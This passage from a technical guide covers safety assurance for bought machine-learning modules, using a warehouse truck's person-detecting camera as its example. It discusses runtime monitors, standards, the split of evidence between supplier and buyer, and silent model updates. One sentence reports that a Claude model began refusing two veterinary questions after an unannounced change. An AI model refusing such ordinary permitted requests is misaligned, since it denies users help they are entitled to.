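The monitor may still be worth having. If the camera misses everybody when it is out of domain, then without a monitor it would miss 1 person in 100 for this reason alone, ten times the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000. With the monitor, only 5 encounters in 10,000 are out of domain without an alarm. If the truck responds safely to every alarm, the monitor therefore reduces the rate to 1 in 2,000, which uses up half the allowance.

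The buyer should check whether a quoted false alarm rate applies to each picture or to each encounter. At 5 percent per picture, a camera that takes ten pictures a second will cause a false alarm about every two seconds.

### How well current monitors work

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The second checked whether four properties of the picture, including brightness and saturation, were within the usual range of the training pictures. The third looked for unusual values in the network's last layer. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated pictures.

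The table gives percentages of all pictures. The last column is the share of errors that rejecting the same number of pictures at random would stop.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors left | Good results rejected | Errors stopped by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Picture properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Network's last layer | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
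| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors, but mainly because they rejected 41 percent of the pictures. Among the pictures they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7 percent. The monitors of position and picture properties did barely better than chance. The monitor of the network's internals did almost twice as well as chance, but a buyer can't add it to a sealed module. The researchers consider the loss of good results too high for safety-critical systems.

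The monitor of picture properties was more useful when the researchers spoiled the pictures. It rejected almost every picture with added noise. However, it rejected only 19.4 percent of pictures with a medium amount of blur like that of frosted glass, about the same as the 19.1 percent of unspoiled pictures it rejected, even though this blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6 percent.

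A monitor can perform poorly even with access to the network's internal values. *TRIM* (2026) uses these values to predict failures of a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. Its best monitor has a false alarm rate of 24 percent when set to catch half of the failures, 64 percent when set to catch 90 percent, and 76 percent when set to catch 95 percent. The 5 percent false alarm rate assumed in the warehouse example is therefore generous. With the last of these settings, only about 1 alarm in 80 there would be real.

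Rules written for a specific task can do much better. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) checks, among other things, whether a driving system's detections stay consistent over time. It caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few tests, the true detection rate could be as low as about 80 percent, and the paper puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 3.6 percent.

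A monitor can also get worse as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that keeps learning after deployment. In simulation, its false alarm rate was normally 8 to 9 percent but rose to between 19 and 37 percent under "compound drift", when failures became frequent. Learning can also make the monitor miss more failures. When it adjusted its threshold after every task, it flagged only 29 percent of failing tasks, compared with 94 percent when it adjusted only after successes.

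### What the truck should do on an alarm

When a module's output is in doubt, the system can replace it with a safe value, as *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains. For a person detector, the safe value is "person present", which would stop the truck. But stopping isn't safe everywhere. *Taming Silent Failures* warns that a false alarm could make a car brake suddenly on a clear motorway.

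Slowing down is often enough. At 1 metre per second instead of 2, the truck's stopping distance falls from 3 metres to between 0.75 and 1.5, depending on how much of it is due to reaction time. The camera also takes twice as many pictures as the truck approaches each person. The National Academies recommend this kind of response for vehicles, along with brighter headlights and a wide berth around unfamiliar objects that might move. Twelve short slowdowns a day would delay the warehouse's work only slightly, but if staff had to restart the truck by hand that often, somebody would probably switch the monitor off.

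How the truck responds to uncertainty can also depend on where it is. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) found that vehicles perform better if they accept more uncertainty when the situation carries little risk. With the same uncertainty estimate, the truck could keep its speed in a fenced lane but slow down at a crossing.

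*RESCUE* (2026) calculated whether acting on a monitor's alarms would save more work than it wasted for two robot control models. For one model, the monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but on average only after 133 of the 220 steps in a failed task, when most of the work had already been wasted. Acting on its alarms would save work overall only if the false alarm rate were 1.0 percent or less, and the actual rate was 7.25 percent. For the other model, the limit was 0.45 percent and the actual rate was 7.04 percent. These limits are based only on wasted work. A buyer who wants to prevent injuries can accept far more false alarms, but still needs the alarm to come before the truck is within 3 metres of the person.

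### Errors in the monitor itself

The National Academies object that a monitor can make errors too if it relies on learned perception, for instance to recognize fog, and that these errors can also threaten safety. Detecting new kinds of objects is especially difficult. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network may represent both alike, and a monitor that uses this representation can't tell them apart. Engineers can test a monitor on unusual examples that they kept out of its training. But the result is valid only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the monitor will meet in operation, which nobody can check before deployment.

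This objection applies much less to simple sensors. A light sensor can fail too, but engineers can test it over its whole range, as they can a voltage regulator. The truck's laser scanner is even more useful because it detects that something is in the way without having to recognize a person. It can still miss things, such as somebody lying below its beam.

The buyer can also have the truck drive slowly unless its measurements match conditions in which the camera passed its test, rather than at full speed until the monitor raises an alarm. An unfamiliar situation then leads to full speed only if the monitor misclassifies it as a tested one. The drawback is slower work wherever the buyer has tested little.

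Several layers of monitoring can catch more dangerous situations than a single layer. Two monitors that each catch 80 percent of these situations would together catch 96 percent if their failures were independent. If each had a 5 percent false alarm rate, the combined rate would be almost 10 percent. Independence is doubtful when both monitors depend on similar signals, since thick dust can impair both a laser scanner and a camera.

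Once the truck is in service, the buyer can measure some things that no earlier test could show. Whenever the scanner stops the truck, staff can check the recording to see whether a person was there, whether the camera reported them and whether the monitor raised an alarm. If the camera missed a person and the monitor raised no alarm, staff have found a gap in the monitor, usually without anyone getting hurt. They can't find people the scanner also missed this way, so the buyer also needs near-miss reports from people who work in the aisles.

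## What evidence the supplier and the buyer must each provide

The warehouse buyer now has test results, a monitor and some questions that the supplier has not answered. Before the truck drives among people, the buyer has to turn these into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Some of the evidence, such as an account of the training data, must come from the supplier, and the rest must come from the buyer. Standards for conventional parts already divide this work, and several committees are adapting the division to machine learning.

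### Safety manuals and assumed contexts

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, requires a safety manual as well as a data sheet for a part with a safety function. The manual states what the part can do, how it can fail and how often, and what assumptions those figures depend on. For software, it also lists known defects. The buyer would learn from the manual for the truck's laser scanner how small and how dark an object the scanner can detect, how to mount it and how often to check it.

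Chip makers often start designing a chip before they know which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, therefore lets them develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and designs the chip to suit. It might assume, for example, that a separate circuit restarts the chip whenever it stops responding for 100 milliseconds. The buyer then checks every assumption against the real car. If the circuit is missing, the buyer can add one, ask the supplier to change the chip, or show that the difference does no harm.

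This method suits ML modules because suppliers nearly always develop them without knowing the buyer's system. The buyer can use a tape measure to confirm an assumption that the camera sits between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the floor. But to confirm that "the pictures resemble the training data", the buyer needs the supplier to provide something to compare them with, such as the reference curves that some monitors use.

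Other parts of the conventional approach work less well. IEC 61508 gives credit for an orderly development process, in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard, points out that nobody can trace the details of a trained model to its intended function in this way. IEC 61508 also accepts software that has worked well in service, if the earlier conditions of use were close enough to the new ones, so ten thousand cameras working well in bright supermarkets would be weak evidence that the same software will work in a dim warehouse.

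### EASA's procedure for bought models

Section C.3.1.13 of the *Concept Paper* that EASA published in March 2024 gives the most explicit procedure for bought models. The paper is guidance for companies that want approval for an aviation system. A company that builds someone else's model into its system is the buyer. Before using the model, the buyer carries out an impact assessment (objective RU-01) that covers six points. The right-hand column applies them to the warehouse.

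| Point to assess | Question for the warehouse truck |
|---|---|
| Do the intended behaviours match? | Does the module report people, or only faces? |
| Do the ODDs match? | Did the supplier design it for 1–10 lux and a camera 0.6 m above the floor? |
| Is the performance good enough? | Does it miss at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters? |
| Is the technical documentation adequate? | Does it give miss rates for each band of light and distance? |
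| Are there licensing or legal restrictions? | Does the licence allow use in safety equipment? |
| What development level does the application require? | How rigorous must the evidence be, if a miss can kill? |

The buyer then analyses the model's functions to confirm that they fit the system's requirements and design (RU-02). A module that takes one picture per second, as the PA1 does, would probably fail this analysis even if it recognized people perfectly.

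The buyer must also identify functions that the system won't use and prepare to deactivate them (RU-03), because unused software can still cause a failure, as Ariane 5's leftover alignment software did. Deactivation is harder in a neural network, because the same parameters usually serve several functions. A buyer can ignore a detector's reports of bags, but can't remove the part of the network that recognizes them. A hospital using a general-purpose language model can at best restrict its inputs and check its outputs.

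EASA puts models that the buyer must convert for the hardware they will run on in category 1, and models that come ready to run, for instance as a software library already verified on that hardware, in category 2. A trained model such as PeopleNet, meant for customers with their own camera and processor, will usually be in category 1. A sealed camera module is closer to category 2.

Converting a trained model into the version that will be used can change its answers, for example if the conversion rounds the parameters to save memory. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes a process in which engineers train and verify the model, write an exact description of it, build the aircraft version from that description, and show that this version behaves the same as the original. The description omits details that matter only for training, such as the learning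 rate, so a supplier could give it to a buyer without revealing everything about how the model was trained.

### What the supplier's documents can cover

EASA assigns each of its learning objectives to a source of evidence:

| Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Description of the model's architecture (LM-01) | The buyer must provide it |
| Requirements for the training process (LM-02) | Not needed |
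| Records of training and analysis of the learning process (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | The supplier's documents, or the buyer if they are insufficient |
| Verification of the trained model (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | The buyer, unless the model comes ready to run |
| Conversion for the hardware (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | The buyer, if the model needs converting |
| Verification of the running model, and integration (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | The buyer |
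| Test data (DM-01 to DM-05, DM-07) | The buyer |

The third row is the difficult one. It includes the training results, any later simplification of the model, and evidence that training can be repeated with similar results. If the supplier's documents don't cover these, the buyer has to meet the objectives without the training data or the training software. In practice, the buyer must persuade the supplier to provide the evidence or choose another product. Even the first row could rule out a product like the Person Sensor, whose maker kept details of its model secret.

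The same row asks for a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data (LM-04). EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √( (d × ln(2n / d) + ln(1 / δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a neural network, and the supplier has 7.6 million pictures, as NVIDIA had for PeopleNet. With δ at 5 percent, the formula guarantees only that the error rate rises by less than about 60 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 124 billion pictures.

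EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks. It suggests instead calculating a limit from a large separate test set, which works for models of any complexity. The buyer's test in the warehouse provides this second kind of limit.

This is one reason the buyer still has to build a test data set. Another is that EASA wants the test data for safety-related systems to share no data points with the training data, and a buyer who doesn't know the training data can be sure of this only by making new recordings. The test data must also represent the buyer's own ODD. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and counting the examples in each, but warns that such checks may be too shallow for pictures, because nobody can codify every possible background. Recordings made in the real aisles include the real backgrounds, so nobody has to list them.

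### The aviation rules in preparation

EASA's procedure is not yet law. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA explained in a trade magazine, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation.

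A second proposal is meant to link these general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other domains. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September 2026 the second proposal was still to come and EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first.

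The *Concept Paper* is also being revised. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds further AI techniques and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's summary of both documents for a September conference of aviation authorities doesn't mention bought models. A buyer should therefore check that the new issue still includes the reuse objectives before basing a project on them.

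ED-324, which SAE International publishes in America as ARP6983, would give aviation companies an industry standard for developing learned components. Its first issue covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change in operation. It leaves out information security and human factors. Companies also can't use it for the most critical functions, because it stops at development assurance level C, which is for failures that clearly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work but are unlikely to kill anyone. By that measure, a camera whose failure alone could kill a warehouse worker would be out of scope.

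SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents, including worked examples, expected in mid-2027.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

The car industry already has a document on the safety of AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that fails to detect a person in the rain. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies these standards to a program that estimates a battery's charge. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, but conventional software that prepares a model's input stays under ISO 26262, even when it is part of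 the AI system.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 derives safety requirements for the AI part of a vehicle. They include the requirements that the rest of the vehicle places on that part, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation. The buyer of a module has to supply the first of these. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this assumption is false for cars that drive themselves on some roads and hand over to a driver elsewhere. The warehouse buyer did this conversion when working out the tolerable miss rate.

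AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, is free and not limited to cars. It has six stages, each with a template for the matching part of the safety case. AMLAS mostly describes a team that trains its own model, so a buyer has to divide the stages:

| AMLAS stage | Result | Who can provide it for a bought camera |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component's role, surroundings and safety requirements | Buyer |
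| Requirements | Required performance and robustness | Buyer |
| Data | Data for development, internal tests and final verification | Supplier for the first two, buyer for the last |
| Learning | The model, and a log of the choices behind it | Supplier |
| Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen | Buyer |
| Deployment | Tests in the complete system, and checks on its assumptions | Buyer |

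ISO/PAS 8800 will be more familiar than AMLAS to a car maker's suppliers, and its requirements fit the other standards in their contracts. AMLAS is better for finding gaps in the argument, because a buyer who fills in its templates soon notices that the sections on data and learning are empty. With either document, the buyer still needs the supplier to provide the missing information.

### Contracts between components

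The truck's camera, scanner and brakes depend on one another, so evidence about each is useful only if it fits with the evidence about the others. Engineers can describe this with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. The voltage regulator guarantees 4.75 to 5.25 volts if its input and temperature are within range, which meets the needs of a chip that accepts 4.5 to 5.5 volts. If every component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumptions, the whole chain works.

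Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend such contracts for learned perception too. They want each contract to define the meaning of what the components exchange, including units, how long a report remains valid and what the module sends when it can't tell. The last item matters on the truck because the brake controller can't distinguish an empty aisle from a taped-over lens if the camera sends nothing in both cases.

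A supplier can't guarantee that a camera will report everybody, so the guarantee has to be a probability. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking such systems, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, so a run in which the assumption fails also counts as a success. Suppose the camera's contract assumes at least 100 lux, which is true in 80 percent of encounters, and the camera misses 2 percent of people in that light. It breaks the contract in 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percent of encounters and satisfies it in 98.4 percent. If the supplier narrows the assumption to a band of light that occurs in only 10 percent of encounters, the same camera satisfies the contract in 99.8 percent. A buyer should ask separately how often the assumption holds and how often the guarantee holds when it does.

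The failure probabilities of modules in a chain can be added only if they refer to the same mix of encounters. If, in that mix, the camera fails in at most 0.1 percent of encounters and the brakes in at most 0.01 percent, one or the other fails in at most 0.11 percent, even if their failures are related.

A perception contract uses no probabilities. Instead, it lists every output that the module might give in each real situation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses these contracts for control systems. For a person 8 metres away, the contract might allow any reported distance from 7 to 9 metres. Engineers then try to prove that the truck stops in time for every output on the list. The proof fails if the list includes "no person" for the whole approach, but if the list leaves that out, the real camera will sometimes break the contract. Networks depend on their surroundings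 in such complicated ways that the researchers can only use data to check whether a module keeps to its list. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds that no existing method of this type gives a guarantee when the appearance of the surroundings changes.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a method that works with a sealed module. An expert names the conditions that matter, such as bright and dark, and supplies recordings of each. Engineers run the module on the recordings and tabulate how often it gives each output. Software then combines the tables with a model of the system's conventional parts and calculates the probability of an accident over a sequence of conditions, such as a bright hall followed by a dim aisle. The warehouse buyer could do this with the test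 recordings. However, as with any list of conditions, the expert may leave out one that matters, such as the flickering lamps.

Herd and colleagues treat their estimate for each situation as a separate contract. In principle, one component's guarantee can then serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions, but they have so far tried the approach only on single components.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of suppliers

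The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider to supply instructions similar to a data sheet, which state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and which foreseeable circumstances may affect it.

A company that sells a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider to give enough information, technical access and help for the provider to meet its own duties. The rule exempts free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose models. A buyer who adapts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and the original provider must then cooperate. But it need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The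 buyer should therefore check for such a statement before ordering.

Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. The documentation must include the model's architecture, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the origin of its training data. It doesn't have to include an error rate for each customer's task.

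An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Machinery such as the pallet truck also has its own EU regulation, so its builder should check which law governs which part. Until the duties apply, a buyer can obtain the information they require only by making it a condition of the purchase.

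### A division of work for the warehouse camera

Self-assessment has an obvious weakness, whoever does it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers can't earn trust by vouching for themselves, and that assessors without a financial interest in the AI industry should evaluate the complete system in use, including the people and rules around it. The buyer isn't neutral either, having already paid for the camera and promised a delivery date. For the truck, the evidence could be divided like this:

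| Subject | Supplier | Buyer | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | States the exact model, camera, lens and threshold | Checks that the delivered units match | Compares both with the test records |
| Conditions | Lists tested conditions and assumptions of use | Writes the use domain and confirms each assumption | Walks through the building looking for anything missing |
| Training data | Describes sources, camera heights and known gaps | Looks for gaps that matter in the warehouse | Inspects samples in confidence |
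| Performance | Gives misses and false alarms in each band, with the number of people tested | Tests whole encounters in the warehouse | Watches some tests and relabels a sample |
| Failures | Lists known failures and reports new ones | Shows that the scanner and the monitor deal with them | Looks for cases in which camera and scanner fail together |
| Whole truck | States delays and the signal for an unusable picture | Derives the tolerable miss rate and writes the safety case | Tries to refute the safety case |

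The buyer remains responsible for the result even if the camera is certified. An assessor who has examined only the supplier's laboratory can't know that the cleaners at the buyer's site mop in dim light.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers have good reasons not to publish their training data. Collecting it costs a lot, a competitor could copy it, and the pictures may show other customers' staff. But they can provide most of the evidence in the table without publishing the data, and an assessor bound by confidentiality can inspect the rest.

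*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that standards require suppliers to provide a packaged test environment in which outsiders can rerun the tests. Rerunning them would show whether the supplier calculated its figures correctly, but not whether they hold in the warehouse. The environment would be more useful if buyers could also run it on their own computers with their own recordings. A hospital could then test a model on real letters without sending them to anyone, so the supplier couldn't tune the next version to those test cases.

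If a supplier keeps secret which version of the model is in the camera, the buyer can't connect any test result to the product. More testing can't make up for that, so the buyer should choose another supplier.

### Is it still worth buying ready-made?

Engineers buy parts to save work, but under this procedure they still have to do much of it. Suppose the camera costs €500 and the tests in the warehouse cost €60,000. For a company with one truck, the tests cost 120 times as much as the camera. For a company with 200 trucks in the same building, they add €300 per truck.

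But a company that developed its own camera would need the same tests, and would have to collect and label the training data first. At 50 cents a picture, a collection as large as PeopleNet's would cost €3.8 million. Buying a camera still saves that money, but the buyer can't rely on tests that somebody else has already paid for, as the buyer of a regulator can.

A truck builder with many customers can test the camera it buys in ten very different warehouses and publish the conditions in which it worked. It can then ask each new customer to confirm that its warehouse meets those conditions and to run a much shorter test. This makes the builder a supplier too, so it needs to write the kind of document it wanted from the camera's maker.

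The amount of evidence should also depend on how far the system relies on the module. EASA takes this view of AI tools in aviation organizations. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The truck's builder could apply the same idea by adding a second laser scanner. If the first scanner fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters, the second could miss up to 1 in 730 of the encounters where the first fails, and the truck would still have no more than one collision in 100 years. The second scanner might well achieve this if it is mounted low enough to detect somebody lying on the floor. The camera could then stay on the truck to slow it down early and make the ride smoother. The truck's builder could leave the camera out of the safety case, provided that its output cannot override the scanners.

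## Keeping the approval valid when the module or the setting changes

The truck's safety case relies on tests of one camera module in one warehouse. If the supplier delivers a retrained model or the warehouse replaces its lamps, those tests no longer cover the combination in use. A voltage regulator's printed limits still apply when the factory changes its process, but limits measured on one model may not hold after retraining, as the copies of ResNet-50 showed.

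A module changes when the supplier retrains it, compresses it to fit a cheaper chip, or moves it to new hardware. If the module is a hosted service, the supplier can replace the model without the buyer doing anything. The setting changes when the truck goes to a second warehouse, an engineer mounts the camera higher, or different people start working in the aisles.

### Four kinds of change

EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved model and, for each kind, lists which of its objectives a company must meet again.

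| Kind of change | Example from aviation | Warehouse equivalent | Earlier evidence that still counts | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | The truck goes to a second warehouse | Most requirements, choice of model | Limits of the conditions, data, tests |
| Application | An aircraft detector must detect drones | The camera must report forklifts | Almost none | Nearly everything |
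| Development environment | The developers use a newer version of their training software | The same | Conditions, data | Training, tests |
| Inference platform | The model runs on new hardware | The camera gets a new chip | Conditions, data, training | Conversion, tests on the new hardware |

EASA expects a new installation to change the limits of the conditions but not the list of parameters. Sometimes the list has to change too. If the second warehouse is a cold store, frost on the lens may matter, and the first warehouse's list has no row for it.

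None of the four fits the most common update, in which the supplier retrains the model on new pictures. The buyer should treat a retrained or compressed model as a new model and repeat all the performance tests. *Alteron* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, reports the most regressions after distillation, a compression method in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 46 to 73 percent between versions, but the pass rate in a test that inserts extra spaces into the text fell from 69 to 45 percent.

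### Hosted services that change under their users

Buyers of hosted modules have had this problem for years. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same photographs to image recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. One service, which they don't identify, changed its top label for 16 percent of 1,650 private photographs and 6 percent of 5,000 public ones. Two services also changed the capitalization of their labels, which could break a program that looks for "Dog" and receives "dog". Customers got no notice of these changes, and the network address they used stayed the same.

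Cummaudo and colleagues recommended dated versions, and suppliers of language models now offer something similar. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found versioned names at all nine companies it examined, but only five documented a name that keeps customers on one fixed version. Other names refer to different models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for instance, covered ten releases in 19 months. None of the nine companies lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

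In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues searched for unannounced changes in 189 hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or word fragments) of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers looked for sudden large jumps. They found 37, a little under one per model per year. Of these, 34 were in models whose parameters anyone can download, and none were in OpenAI's 19 models. No supplier confirmed a change, and some jumps may come from new hardware or software rather than a new model.

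A module's behavior can change even when its version name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose name Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. During the study, one measured component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. The version name specifies the model's parameters, but not the software that runs it.

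A new version of a module can be right more often overall and still make errors that the old one didn't. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive language models the same instructions for grading how relevant a text is to a search query. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5 raised agreement with human grades from about 53 to 58 percent, yet 5.7 percent of the grades went from right to wrong. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut agreement from about 58 to 37 percent, and 28 percent of the grades went from right to wrong. (The paper describes this as 28 percent of the older model's correct grades, but agreement could fall by 21 points only if it is a share of all grades.) With instructions that split the task into separate questions, the same replacement raised agreement from about 45 to 48 percent.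 Another customer may use different instructions, so a buyer can't rely on that customer's experience with an update.

An update can also change which inputs a module gets right without changing its average accuracy. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly before an update and 7 after it, but three of the original seven were now wrong and three others were now right.

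Updates are especially likely to disturb behaviour the buyer never specified. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, both now old models. Performance got worse in 22.9 percent of cases, and drops of more than 20 percent were almost twice as common for requirements the instructions left out. If a hospital's summaries happen to begin with the patient's allergies and doctors have come to rely on that, the hospital should write it into the instructions and test for it.

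### Does long service count as evidence?

For many conventional parts, engineers accept long trouble-free use as evidence. Delseny and colleagues describe this practice for the processors that aircraft makers buy, which are too complex to examine fully. The buyer considers how long and how widely customers have used the processor, and whether they are finding fewer new faults over time. Experience with phones and household appliances is relevant to an aircraft because every program uses the same strictly defined set of instructions. Testing the aircraft's software on the processor also tests the processor itself.

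An ML module usually serves one specific task, so there are fewer users to learn from. The conditions it meets also vary more from one customer to the next, and nothing limits what can appear in a picture the way an instruction set limits what a processor can be given. A service record also belongs to one version, so if the supplier retrains the model every three months, no version has more than three months of history.

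Missed people are also easy to overlook, because no one is hit if the person steps aside or the scanner stops the truck. Suppose ten trucks operate for a year with 200 encounters a day each, or 730,000 in total, and the scanner fails for 1 in 10,000 of the people the camera misses. If the camera misses 1 person in 1,000, the fleet has a 93 percent chance of a year without a collision. If it misses 1 in 100, the chance is still 48 percent. A year without collisions is therefore weak evidence of how well the camera detects people. A count of the people the scanner detected but the camera missed would be far more informative, because it would be about 730 with the better camera and 7,300 with the worse one.

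Field data can still count if the earlier use was close enough to the new one, as IEC 61508 requires for software. European railway rules similarly let a company justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one that has similar functions and interfaces and operates under similar conditions. For the camera, this means the same version at the same height, with similar light, clothing and racks. The record must also include the number of encounters and a way of finding misses that doesn't depend on the camera. Data from the buyer's own trucks in the same building come closest to meeting these conditions.

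### What the buyer should do

The buyer first records exactly what passed the tests, including the model version, camera, lens, threshold, compression setting and chip, and turns off automatic updates. EASA wants companies to keep data sets and tools under version control too, so the buyer also archives the recordings, the labels and the program that counted the misses. With a downloaded model, the buyer can store the file's hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies its models this way. Turning off updates also blocks security fixes, so the contract should let the buyer install those without a new model.

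The contract should also require notice, perhaps 90 days, of any change that could affect the output. For hosted models, Abraham and Bucknall recommend that suppliers disclose changes to the model, hidden instructions, content filters and the routing of requests. The supplier should keep the old version available until the buyer has finished testing the new one. The buyer also needs explicit permission to test, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Similarly, the truck's builder needs the warehouse to promise notice before it changes its lamps, floors or work clothes.

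To judge an update, the buyer runs the old and new versions on a reference set of recordings from the original test, including the staged rare cases. The supplier should not receive this set. Most encounters will have the same result with both versions, so the buyer can concentrate on those that changed. If a sealed camera doesn't accept recordings, the buyer can place dummies at marked positions in the building and run the same course with each version.

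The buyer should also rerun part of the set on a schedule, in case a change arrives without notice. The rerun can be small. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays and compared five pairs of versions. Each change of version shifted the average grade, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Grading the same 20 essays again was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest required about 100. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year per model, but fewer than a quarter of the hosted models they could reach return the probabilities it requires. The check also shows only that something changed, so the buyer should run the full reference set after an alarm.

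How much testing the buyer has to repeat depends on what changed. With a new chip, the buyer runs the reference set and measures how long the camera takes to report a person. With new lamps, the buyer needs recordings made in the new light. With a retrained model, the buyer needs to run the whole reference set and some fresh encounters, because nobody can predict which abilities have got worse. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that different versions of Claude handled database and login functions consistently but often failed to produce structured data.

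Finally, the buyer needs a fallback. One of the versions in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable before the work was finished, and a hospital that lost its model this way would need staff who can write the summaries themselves. The truck can drive slowly and rely on its scanner. A more complex fallback is to use the new model but send doubtful cases to the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this with the riskiest 10 percent of questions and found a clear gain in only one of three cases, because going back to the old model also undoes some of the update's improvements.

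### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to deal with the same problem in medical software. Manufacturers normally need a new review before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes frequent retraining impractical. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

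- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the acceptance criteria and how users will receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

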